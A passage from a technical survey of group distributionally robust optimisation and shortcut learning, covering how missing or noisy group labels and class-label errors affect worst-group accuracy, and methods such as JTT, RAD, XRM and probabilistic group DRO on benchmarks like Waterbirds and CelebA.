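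A second shortcut creates the same problem even when the labels for the first are perfect. Suppose the Waterbirds photographs also had a watermark that matched the class in 95% of images, independently of the background. Balancing the four groups of class and background would make the background useless for predicting the class, but the watermark would still match the class in 95% of the images in every group. The model would then be more likely to rely on the watermark. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes how suppressing one shortcut can amplify others.

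Defining the groups by both attributes solves this in principle, but each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. The watermark example would have eight. Only 5% of the 56 waterbirds on land would also have the wrong watermark, so the smallest group would have about three images. No weighting could make three images represent a whole group, and a network could easily memorise them.

### Leaving a group out

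Gourabathina and colleagues also consider what happens when a group is missing from the group DRO objective. They prove that any set of two or more groups contains at least one whose omission means that either the ERM solution is also optimal for group DRO on the remaining groups, or some optimal group DRO solution is worse than ERM on the omitted group.

The proof starts from the fact that ERM minimises the average loss. Any model with different group losses must therefore be worse than ERM on at least one group, since otherwise its average would be lower. If group DRO on all the groups gives such a model, the proof omits a group $G_i$ on which that model is worse than ERM. If the worst loss among the remaining groups stays the same, the original model is still optimal and still worse than ERM on $G_i$. If that worst loss falls, the new model's loss on $G_i$ must be at least as high as the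 original model's, since otherwise the new model would have a lower worst-group loss on the full set of groups. A separate argument, which omits the group on which ERM has the lowest loss, covers the case where ERM already solves the full problem.

The theorem guarantees its result for at least one group, not every group, and in the main case the proof uses a group on which full group DRO was already worse than ERM. On Waterbirds, that could be the landbirds on land, which lose some accuracy when training concentrates on birds on atypical backgrounds. The theorem therefore doesn't show that leaving out a minority group makes group DRO worse than ERM for that group.

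Gourabathina and colleagues do produce such harm in synthetic data. Each example has five features that determine the class and two shortcut features. In the known groups, one shortcut feature correlates positively with the class and the other negatively, while in the unknown group the signs are reversed. ERM trains on all the examples, but group DRO gives the unknown group zero weight. Group DRO's accuracy on the unknown group was 6.0 to 40.3 points lower than ERM's. In the worst case, with one known group and an unknown group 30% of its size, ERM reached 85.1% and group DRO 44.8%.

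The design makes a large loss likely because, with only one known group, group DRO amounts to ordinary training on that group, and the model is then tested on data where both shortcuts are reversed. In practice, an unrecognised group's members are mixed in with the known groups, so their weight can't be set to zero, though it may still be too small to protect them.

### When an imperfect grouping is good enough

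The same paper has evidence that incomplete groups can still help. Gourabathina and colleagues trained group DRO to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from CheXpert, using groups defined by class and race or by class and gender. They then tested it on all 12 combinations of class, race and gender. Worst-group accuracy was 69.6% with race and 70.0% with gender, compared with 41.7% for ERM. On CivilComments, they gave group DRO labels for only one identity at a time and tested it on all eight. Worst-group accuracy was 66.7% when the labels marked mentions of Black people, 62.9% for LGBTQ people and 63.3% for Muslims, compared with 48.0% for ERM.

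Much of this gain may come from the class labels rather than the attribute labels. Gourabathina and colleagues also trained a model with ERM and then retrained its classifier with balanced classes, which uses no attribute labels in training. This method's worst-group accuracy was 71.1% and 71.2% on CheXpert, slightly higher than group DRO's, and between 61.5% and 63.1% on CivilComments. If a model fails mainly by missing a rare class, any grouping based partly on class labels will separate many of the failures.

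Sagawa and colleagues had already tested an imperfect grouping on CelebA, using a strong L2 penalty. They replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four attributes that they didn't expect to matter: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender and 37.8% for ERM.

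This result is compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues on the same dataset because the two groupings separate blond men from other people to very different degrees. Men make up 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA. If 90% of blond men wore no lipstick and 90% of blond women wore it, men would make up about 35% of the blond people without lipstick. Raising that group's weight would therefore help blond men much more than raising the weight of Zhou and colleagues' second group, where they make up 2.7%.

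The lipstick experiment doesn't show whether the loss of 7.8 points came from the substitute attribute or from dividing 1,387 blond men among so many groups, because Sagawa and colleagues made both changes at once.

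## What happens when group labels are wrong?

A few wrong group labels can undo much of the benefit of balancing when the minority group is small. Mislabelling even a small fraction of the much larger common group adds many false examples to the minority group, and these can outnumber the genuine ones.

The effect of group-label noise, meaning errors in the group labels but not in the class labels, is easy to calculate for Waterbirds. Suppose an annotator records the wrong background for a random share $p$ of the images but always gets the bird right. The group labelled "waterbirds on land" then has about $56(1-p)$ waterbirds that are really on land and $1057p$ that are on water. The last column of the table shows how often the true background matches the class when all four labelled groups have equal weight.

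| Wrong background labels | Images labelled "waterbirds on land" | Genuine share | Background matches class after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56 | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 66 | 84% | 58% |
| 5% | 106 | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 156 | 32% | 84% |
| 50% | 557 | 5% | 95% |

With 5% noise, the background matches the class in 75% of the weighted data instead of 50%, which restores more than half of the shortcut's advantage over guessing.

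Group DRO can partly compensate for wrong group labels because it adjusts the group weights during training. At 5% noise, putting all the weight on the two groups labelled as minorities would reduce the match between the shortcut feature and the class to 50%. At 10% noise, the same weights would reduce it only to 68%, so no choice of group weights would remove the shortcut.

Label noise also hides part of the worst-group error that group DRO is meant to minimise. At 10% noise, the background-only classifier gets every real waterbird on land wrong, but its measured error on that group is only 32%. This is still much higher than the 7% error of the hypothetical classifier that uses the bird, so group DRO would still favour the bird classifier. It would favour the background classifier only if more than about 41% of the background labels were wrong. However, a real network can combine both cues,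 so its worst-group accuracy may fall at much lower noise levels.

### The theory for balanced data

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, derive the effect for two equally common classes. Let each minority group make up a share $\pi_0$ of the data, and let noise flip the attribute label with probability $p$. The share of the data labelled as each minority group is then

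$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac12-\pi_0\right)$$

If the developer subsamples until the labelled groups are equal in size, the true share of each minority group becomes

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\pi_0^{(p)}} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\tfrac12-\pi_0^{(p)}\right)}$$

A minority group's share of the balanced data is 1/4 when the labels are correct. It falls to $\pi_0$, the group's original share, when the label error rate $p$ is 1/2, because the labels then carry no information and balancing has no effect. With $\pi_0 = 2.5\%$ and $p = 5\%$, the share is 12.6%, or about a quarter of the class, as in the Waterbirds table.

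Stromberg and colleagues prove that subsampling and reweighting give the same worst-group accuracy in this setting. As noise increases, this accuracy falls steadily to ERM's level, but never below it. The proof covers a linear classifier trained with squared error on unlimited data. It also assumes that the features have the same spread in every group and that changing the background shifts them equally for both classes. With limited data, subsampling's results varied more than reweighting's in the experiments, probably because subsampling discards examples at random.

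### Guarantees under noisy labels

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) studies fairness constraints instead of group DRO. Such a constraint might require a model to identify positive cases in every group about as often as it does overall. Wang, Guo and colleagues ask how far a model that satisfies the constraint on the noisy groups can violate it on the true groups.

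Their bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let $p_j$ be the distribution of the true group $j$ and $\hat p_j$ that of the examples labelled $j$. If the distance between them is at most $\gamma_j$, the violation on the true group is at most $\gamma_j$. By the same reasoning, a group's true error rate can exceed its measured one by at most $\gamma_j$.

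Developers rarely know this distance. Wang and colleagues prove that it is no larger than the share of the group's true members with wrong labels, provided that the noise leaves the group's size unchanged. With $G$ for the true group and $\hat G$ for the label,

$$P(G=j)=P(\hat G=j)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; TV(p_j,\hat p_j)\le P(\hat G\ne G\mid G=j)$$

Random errors break this condition when a group is rare. With 10% noise on Waterbirds, the "waterbirds on land" group grows from 56 images to 156, of which 68% are really on water. Because the background is visible in the photographs, the distance is about 0.68, whereas an estimate that overlooked the condition would be 0.10 or less.

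Wang and colleagues propose two training methods that require different knowledge of the label noise. The simpler one needs only an upper limit $\gamma_j$ on the noise in each group, which might come from census data on how often a postcode gives the wrong socioeconomic group. Training enforces the constraint for every distribution within $\gamma_j$ of the labelled group's distribution. This is cautious, since many of those distributions could never result from the actual errors.

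The other method, soft group assignment, needs the probability of each true group given each noisy label. A developer can estimate these probabilities from a smaller dataset that has both true and noisy labels. Each example gets weights for how likely it is to belong to each true group, and the constraint must hold for every set of weights consistent with the estimates. The two labels can describe different attributes, such as country of residence and language spoken at home. The version with a convergence guarantee may need too much computation, so Wang and colleagues also give a practical version without the guarantee.

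They tested both methods on the Adult dataset, with three race groups, and on a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, with three education groups. With correct labels on Adult, adding the constraints raised the error rate only from 14.5% to 14.6%. They then reassigned 10% to 50% of people to a random wrong group.

When trained on the noisy labels as if they were correct, the model violated the constraints on the true groups by larger amounts as noise increased. Its error rate hardly changed, and it still satisfied the constraints on the noisy groups, so a developer with only the noisy labels would have seen no sign of a problem.

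Both robust methods satisfied the constraints on average at every noise level, but their error rates were higher, and the simpler method generally had the highest. The error rate matters because a classifier that outputs "negative" for everyone also satisfies the constraints.

### Errors that are not random

The direction of the errors can matter more than their number. If the annotator records 10% of the land backgrounds as water and makes no mistakes the other way, the "waterbirds on land" group has about 50 images, all of which really show land, so balancing still works well. If the annotator instead records 10% of the water backgrounds as land, the group has about 162 images, and only 35% of them really show land. That share stays at 90% or more only if the annotator mislabels no more than six of the 1,057 waterbirds on water.

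Wang and colleagues mention survey respondents who hide their religion, political affiliation or sexual orientation, out of fear or to give a more acceptable answer. If people sometimes hide membership of a minority but never falsely claim it, the labelled minority gets smaller but still contains only real members. But those who hide their membership may differ from those who disclose it, so the labelled members may represent them poorly.

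Labels from an automatic classifier carry another risk, because the classifier may rely on the same shortcut. A background classifier trained on the Waterbirds training set could use the bird as a clue and label many waterbirds on land as "water". The group of waterbirds on land would then lose many of the images that group DRO needs. Wang and colleagues' soft assignments can account for a known bias like this, but their experiments used only random errors.

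### Replacing the labels with the model's mistakes

How common such errors are in practice is uncertain. Stromberg and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues, who found that up to 40% of human class labels for images could be wrong, and they expect similar error rates for attribute labels. Their own method, Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), ignores the attribute labels during training. It is a form of last-layer retraining and has three steps:

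1. Fit a linear classifier to the class with a strong L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and leaves only a few features in use. On data with a shortcut, these should mostly be the shortcut's features.
2. Mark every example that this classifier gets wrong as a minority example.
3. Fit a new linear classifier on all the data, with extra weight on the marked examples, and use it as the final layer.

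When Stromberg and colleagues switched the penalty in the first step to L2, worst-group accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments.

The researchers compared RAD with group subsampling and group reweighting of the last layer. They trained all three methods on half of the validation set, after flipping some of the attribute labels in that half. They kept the correct labels in the other half and used it for model selection. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

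| Dataset | Subsampling: no noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | Reweighting: no noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.1% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| CivilComments | 80.7% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 95.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 86.1% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
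| MultiNLI | 73.2% | 68.0% | 65.9% | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 68.5% |

Stromberg and colleagues emphasise that RAD outperforms methods that rely on group labels when those labels have only 5% noise. At 5%, though, it beats both methods only on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where it was already ahead with correct labels. On CelebA and MultiNLI it beats one and loses to the other. The claim fits 10% noise better, where RAD beats both on every dataset except Colored MNIST, on which it falls between them. At 20% noise it beats both on all five datasets.

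When the labels are correct, RAD scores 5.8 points lower on MultiNLI and 2.6 points lower on CelebA than the better of the two other methods.

The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to refit the last layer directly on data with correct group labels, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend. Every method had such labels for the second half of the validation set, and RAD used them to choose two penalty strengths and the extra weight.

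### Does the size of the minority explain the damage?

The opening calculation implies that noise should do more harm when the minority group is rarer. This can be checked using the group sizes that Stromberg and colleagues publish. The next table shows how rare the smallest group is within its class in the retraining data, what share of the examples labelled as that group would truly belong to it at 5% noise, and how far worst-group accuracy fell at that noise level.

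| Dataset | Smallest group's share of its class | Genuine share at 5% noise | Loss, subsampling | Loss, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50% | 95% | 0.4 points | −0.1 points |
| Colored MNIST | 9.8% | 67% | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| CelebA | 6.0% | 55% | 2.0 points | 3.6 points |
| MultiNLI | 2.2% | 30% | 5.2 points | 5.1 points |

The losses follow the predicted order. Waterbirds is barely affected because the retraining data come from its evenly split validation set, where flipping labels at random moves about as many images into each group as out of it.

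Four datasets are weak evidence, and their order depends on how one measures the loss. On CelebA, reweighting gains about 42 points over a last layer refitted without balancing, so losing 3.6 points is minor. On MultiNLI, it gains only 9 points and loses more than half of that at 5% noise and most of the rest at 10%.

By contrast, Alloula and colleagues saw little harm from noise of up to 10%. Minority size could explain part of the difference, since the shortcut failed in 12.5% of their training examples, compared with 5% of the Waterbirds training set. With the attribute flipped at random in 10% of cases, 56% of the examples labelled as exceptions would be genuine in their data, compared with 32% in Waterbirds.

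The kind of noise probably matters more. According to their appendix, Alloula and colleagues spread the wrong labels over the groups in proportion to how common each group is, rather than flipping the attribute, so a rare group receives few of them. As a result, about 91% of the examples labelled as exceptions are genuine at 10% noise, and more than half are even when 50% of the labels are wrong.

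The reported divergences support this reading. With half the labels wrong, resampling lowers the divergence from the balanced test data to 0.189, and the best possible weights for group DRO lower it to 0.118. Flipping the attribute in half the cases would have left the labels with no information about it, and the divergence would have stayed at 0.527. Spreading the labels as the appendix describes gives exactly the reported 0.189.

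A noise level of 10% therefore means quite different things in the two studies. Alloula and colleagues' result is reassuring for a developer whose labelling errors rarely put common examples into rare groups, but not for one whose annotators confuse two backgrounds equally often in both directions.

Noise in the validation labels can also reduce performance. When Alloula and colleagues selected *Just Train Twice* models with half of the group labels wrong, the AUC on CheXpert fell from 0.791 to 0.705, below ERM's 0.740. On the other three datasets it changed by less than 0.01. Stromberg and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their validation labels correct, and they describe tuning without such labels as an open question.

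### When the class label is wrong

Errors in the class labels cause a different problem. A good model has a high loss on an example with the wrong class label, so methods that give more weight to high-loss examples can treat mislabelled examples as if they came from a neglected group.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) examines how wrong class labels affect distributionally robust methods that use no group labels. One of these methods, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimises the average loss on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss, where $\alpha$ is the proportion of the data in the smallest group that the developer wants to protect. Suppose 20% of the class labels are wrong. A perfect classifier has a high loss on exactly those examples, so with $\alpha$ at 20% or less, CVaR would train it entirely on wrong labels.

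On COMPAS, two robust methods had lower and less stable accuracy than ERM, both on average and in the worst of four groups defined by race or sex. Zhai and colleagues then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples over five rounds, each time training a model with ERM and dropping the 200 examples with the highest loss. On the remaining data, the robust methods became accurate and stable. When 20% of the remaining class labels were flipped, the robust methods got much worse and ERM only slightly worse. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the removal may have missed some outliers or discarded some good data. It could also have removed people who weren't outliers but whose outcomes the model predicted poorly.

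Their remedy, DORO, repeats this filtering throughout training. In each batch, it discards the share $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest loss and applies the robust objective to the rest. With 100 examples, $\epsilon = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 20\%$, it drops the 5 with the highest loss and minimises the average loss on the next 19. The developer has to choose $\epsilon$ without knowing the true error rate. Zhai and colleagues report better accuracy and stability on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments.

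Loss alone can't separate a mislabelled example from a rare one. If a network relies on the background in Waterbirds, its losses are highest on the 240 minority images, which make up 5% of the training set. With $\epsilon = 5\%$, DORO could discard all of them.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its filtering can fail even on the simple task of estimating an average from contaminated data.

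Group DRO can't single out a mislabelled image, but a wrong class label also puts the image in the wrong group, because the class is part of the group label. If 5% of the Waterbirds class labels are wrong, about 175 landbirds on land end up in "waterbirds on land", alongside 53 genuine members. A perfect bird classifier would then have a measured error of 77% in that group, and group DRO would push it to classify landbirds as waterbirds. Wrong background labels only add birds on the wrong background to a group, and those birds still have the right class label. Jo and colleagues found that three Waterbirds species have the wrong class label, which suggests that this problem already affects the benchmark.

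RAD has the same weakness, since its first classifier marks examples as minority when it disagrees with their labels, and this includes mislabelled majority examples. If that classifier relied entirely on the background, mislabelled majority images would make up about half of the marked Waterbirds images at 5% class-label noise, and about two thirds at 10%. A loss function designed to resist label noise doesn't help, because a classifier that ignores wrong labels during training still disagrees with them when it marks examples.

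In a second paper, *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) correct the class labels before running RAD. They replace each example's label with the majority label among its $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. If errors are random and fewer than half the labels are wrong, most neighbours should have the right label. Noisier labels require a larger $k$ to average out chance clusters of errors. Stromberg and colleagues report that one round of this correction significantly improves RAD and a similar method, SELF.

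The correction relies on examples of the same class lying close together in feature space, which is likely if, as the method assumes, the original network was accurate and trained on correct labels. It may work less well for minority groups. If a waterbird on land has features similar to those of landbirds on land, its neighbours could outvote its correct label.

The same correction is less suitable for wrong group labels. Training pulls examples of the same class together in feature space, but it doesn't do this for groups unless the network is trained to distinguish them, so an example's nearest neighbours often belong to other groups.

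## How far can one go with few or no group labels?

On the standard benchmarks, methods that use under a thousand group labels, or none, can come within a few points of group DRO with full labels. They rely on an assumption about the shortcut, usually that a network learns it before it learns the features that matter. The training data alone can't show whether that assumption holds.

### No group labels in training

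Subset DRO requires only a guess at the size of the smallest group. It minimises the CVaR objective from the previous section, which is the average loss on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. No group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can have a higher average loss than this, so keeping it low protects every such group, even if we don't know which examples belong to it.

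The problem is that the examples with the highest losses are spread across the dataset. In *Just Train Twice*, the best $\alpha$ for CelebA was 0.852%, exactly the share of blond men, but the photographs with the highest losses included only 13% of the blond men. On MultiNLI the best $\alpha$ was 50%, which is fairly close to ordinary training.

Other methods use one model to find the neglected examples and another to learn from them. Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains the two side by side. It deliberately biases one of them with the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times the gradient of cross-entropy, so examples that are already easy for the model get the most weight. With $q = 0.7$, the weight at $p = 0.95$ is nearly five times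 the weight at $p = 0.1$.

The other model trains with cross-entropy and gives each example the weight

$$\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased model and the other model. Suppose the biased model gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 for a waterbird on land and 0.95 for a waterbird on water, while the other model gives 0.5 for both. The waterbird on land then has a weight of 0.77 and the waterbird on water 0.07.

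*Just Train Twice* (JTT) looks for the neglected examples only once:

1. Train a network with ERM, but stop before it has fitted every training example.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second network on the new training set with ERM.

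The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager and colleagues proposed in 2021, also starts with a model trained by ERM. It uses that model's errors to split the training data into inferred groups, then trains a new model with a method that needs groups, such as IRM or group DRO.

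### What the early mistakes contain

Learning from Failure, JTT and EIIL all assume that an early or biased model makes mistakes mainly on minority groups. The JTT paper checks this on Waterbirds using group labels kept out of training. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's reported rates.

| Group | Training images | Images in the error set | Share of the group caught | Share of the error set |
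|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% | 53% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 37% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 88% | 19% |

JTT's error set includes nearly all the waterbirds on land, but more than half of it comes from a majority group, waterbirds on water. The researchers suggest that these images appear there because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of what JTT does on Waterbirds seems to be class balancing, which needs no error set.

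The copies weaken the shortcut but do not remove it. With $\lambda = 50$, for example, the share of landbirds on land would fall from 95% to about 51%, and the share of waterbirds on water from 95% to about 76%.

The particular images in the error set matter little. When the researchers swapped each one for a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The assumption is much weaker on MultiNLI, where the worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set.

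They also tried updating the error set during the second round of training, which makes JTT more like subset DRO. On Waterbirds, updating it every 10 passes through the data gave 77.1%, and every 20 passes gave 72.1%. They conclude that keeping the error set fixed is critical, but updating it every 50 passes gave 88.6%, slightly better than never updating it, so the problem seems to be frequent updates.

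### How much accuracy these methods keep

These methods usually still need group labels for model selection. When the JTT researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6% for JTT, from 77.2% to 24.4% for Learning from Failure and from 64.4% to 36.1% for subset DRO. However, JTT needed few validation labels. On Waterbirds, it kept its accuracy with 119 labelled images but lost about 11 points with half as many.

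*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) compares these methods with others that use the validation labels to predict the missing training labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.2% | 47.2% | 66.4% | 58.4% |
| Subset DRO | Validation | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
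| Learning from Failure | Validation | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| EIIL | Validation | 78.7% | 83.3% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Probabilistic group DRO | Validation | 91.0% | 90.0% | 78.9% | 73.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 88.7% | 77.5% | 69.1% |

The weak ERM baseline makes methods that rely only on finding a model's mistakes look better than they are. Idrissi and colleagues' better-tuned ERM outscored subset DRO and Learning from Failure on both image datasets, and on average it nearly matched their own rerun of JTT.

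Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that last-layer retraining could use the same validation labels, so using them only to tune JTT is probably wasteful.

### Predicting the other labels from a few

A classifier trained on a small set of examples labelled with the attribute can predict the attribute for the rest. The labelled set can be small because the classifier has to recognise the attribute, such as being male, rather than the group, such as blond men. For example, a 5% sample of CelebA's validation photographs with the same proportions as the training set would include about eight blond men but over 400 men. Spread Spurious Attribute, a method from 2022, trains such a classifier on both labelled and unlabelled examples and then runs group DRO with the predicted labels.

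Probabilistic group DRO, Ghosal and Li's method, keeps the classifier's uncertainty. If the classifier gives a landbird's background a 60% chance of being water and a 40% chance of being land, the bird counts as 0.6 of a landbird on water and 0.4 of a landbird on land. Write $\hat Q_{ig}$ for the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and $\tilde n_g=\sum_i \hat Q_{ig}$ for the group's estimated size. The objective is group DRO with the size adjustment, applied to these fractions:

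$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i \hat Q_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\}$$

With group labels for 988 CelebA photographs, 5% of the validation set, this method reached 89.4% worst-group accuracy. Ordinary group DRO reached 88.7% with 182,637 labels. The group DRO result had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over three runs, so the comparison is better read as a tie, which is still impressive with about half a percent of the labels.

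Most of the reduction in labelling comes from predicting the group labels. When Ghosal and Li gave group DRO only the most likely group for each example, predicted from the same 5%, it scored 87.5% on both CelebA and Waterbirds. Using the predicted probabilities instead added about two points on each dataset.

The Waterbirds result may be harder to repeat on other datasets because the Waterbirds validation set is evenly split, so the bird doesn't help a classifier trained on that set predict the background. With a skewed set, the classifier could again rely on the bird to predict the background, as described earlier.

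*BARACK* (2022) has a bound that shows how accurate the predictions need to be. If one draws each missing group label at random from the predicted probabilities, then with high probability

$$L_{\text{robust}}(\hat\theta)\;\le\;L^*_{\text{robust}}+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{robust}}$ is the worst-group loss, $L^*_{\text{robust}}$ is its lowest possible value, $r$ measures the error in the predicted probabilities, $q$ is the smallest group's share and $n$ is the number of examples. The bound doesn't require a perfect group classifier to exist, because a classifier can predict the right probabilities without being able to identify every example's group. But the error is divided by the smallest group's share. On Waterbirds, where $q$ is 1.2%, an error of 1% makes $r/q$ about 0.86, before counting the constants that the notation hides.

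### Using a few labels to steer training

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, don't predict group labels at all. They train a network on most of the unlabelled data, then refit its last layer on the rest, with a separate weight for every example. The small labelled set serves only to choose those weights. For each unlabelled example $z_i$, they estimate how raising its weight would change the loss on a labelled group:

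$$-\nabla L_g(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;z_i)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. Inverting it would take far too much computation for a whole network but is manageable for one layer. If the result is negative, giving that example more weight should help the group. They repeat the process, concentrating on the groups with the highest error, and report an average gain of 1.0 point in worst-group accuracy over the best earlier method with the same number of labels.

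A bilevel version of probabilistic group DRO, from September 2026, goes further in the same direction. An attribute classifier that is right on average may still be wrong about the examples that matter most for robustness. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, therefore train it to produce whatever group probabilities lead to a good final model. Their method has two levels. The inner level fits the last layer $W$ by group DRO on the unlabelled data, with the current group probabilities. The outer level adjusts the network's features $\theta$, the attribute classifier's parameters $\phi$ and a constant $\eta$, which controls how far the group weights can move from equal. Leaving out a penalty on large parameters, the outer problem is

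$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\eta}\;\max_g\;L_g^{\text{val}}(W^*,\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{tr}}\,\|\,\pi_\phi)$$

where $W^*$ is the inner solution and $L_g^{\text{val}}$ is the loss on labelled validation examples from group $g$. The second term keeps the predicted group sizes $\pi_\phi$ close to the sizes $\pi_{\text{tr}}$ estimated from labelled data.

Shen and colleagues tested the bilevel method on data that also shift within groups, as when the blond men in CelebA wear glasses only at test time, so the scores are much lower than usual. With 15% of CelebA's validation labels, the method's worst-group accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 66.7% for probabilistic group DRO, 25.0% for ERM and 59.2% for group DRO with all the true labels. On CivilComments, with 3% of the validation labels, the bilevel method scored 68.2%, ERM 36.8% and probabilistic group DRO 16.1%.

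Much of this gain seems to come from training on the labelled validation examples, which the competing methods use only to fit an attribute classifier or choose settings. The method already reached 66.2% on CivilComments with $\eta$ fixed and without controlling the predicted group sizes. Shen and colleagues write that this simpler version beats every baseline, but on Colored MNIST it scored 67.8%, below Spread Spurious Attribute's 70.0%.

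### No group labels for model selection either

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, argue that methods described as label-free still depend on group information, because they need group labels to select models and need every group to appear in the training data. To test the second requirement, they used photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects and left some combinations of shape and colour out of the training set. Most of the existing methods they tried did no better than ERM on the missing combinations.

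Their own method starts with self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without class labels, for instance by teaching it to match two altered copies of the same image. They then freeze the network and train a linear classifier on top of it to predict the classes. A classifier this simple should rely mostly on the shortcut, so they use its output in place of the attribute label.

To train the final network, they use logit adjustment. If $z$ is the attribute, they fit

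$$p(y\mid x,z)\;\propto\;\exp\big(h(x)_y+\log \hat p(y\mid z)\big)$$

and then use only $h$, the network's own score, to classify new images. With true background labels on Waterbirds, a picture of water would add $\ln(1057/184) \approx 1.75$ to the score for "waterbird" relative to "landbird". A picture of land would add 4.13 to the score for "landbird". The added term already accounts for what the background predicts, so the network has to learn the rest from the bird.

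The substitute attribute is also used to select models and decide when to stop training, so no step needs group labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues report that the method matches or beats methods that use group labels for validation, and that it was the only one to improve consistently on ERM when combinations were missing. The linear classifier can only output class labels, so it suits a shortcut that lines up with the classes, like water with waterbirds, better than one that doesn't.

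Pezeshki and colleagues infer the groups with a method called cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which tries to make a pair of networks rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves, and train one network on each.
2. At every step, let each network classify the half it isn't training on. If it confidently disagrees with an example's label, change the label to the network's answer with a probability that rises with its confidence. With two classes, that probability is $2p-1$, so an answer given with 95% confidence changes the label 90% of the time.
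3. Continue training on the altered labels, so that each network increasingly learns the other's mistakes.
4. Repeat with different settings, and keep the pair of networks for which the most labels have changed by the end.
5. Mark every training and validation example that either network gets wrong, judged by its original label. Each combination of class and mark is a group.

One can then use these groups both to train with group DRO and to select models. The table compares the results of group DRO using groups from three sources. Where there are no group labels, the classes serve as the groups. All scores are worst-group accuracy on the human-labelled test groups.

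| Dataset | Classes only | Human labels | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Average | 67.7% | 80.5% | 80.4% |

(The text of the paper gives the first average as 67.3%, but the individual scores average 67.7%.)

Across the study's seven datasets, XRM's groups scored 8.0 points higher on average than human-labelled ones. This lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where XRM's groups scored 69.7% and the human-labelled ones 10.1%. As calculated earlier, dividing Colored MNIST into its original domains leaves the colour shortcut intact. On the other six datasets, XRM's groups scored 0.6 points lower on average.

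XRM's groups work less well with other training methods. When Pezeshki and colleagues subsampled the groups on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 44.6% with XRM's groups and 71.1% with human labels. In Shen and colleagues' tests with shifts inside the groups, XRM scored 51.4% on CelebA. On CivilComments, it scored 25.9%, compared with 36.8% for ERM.

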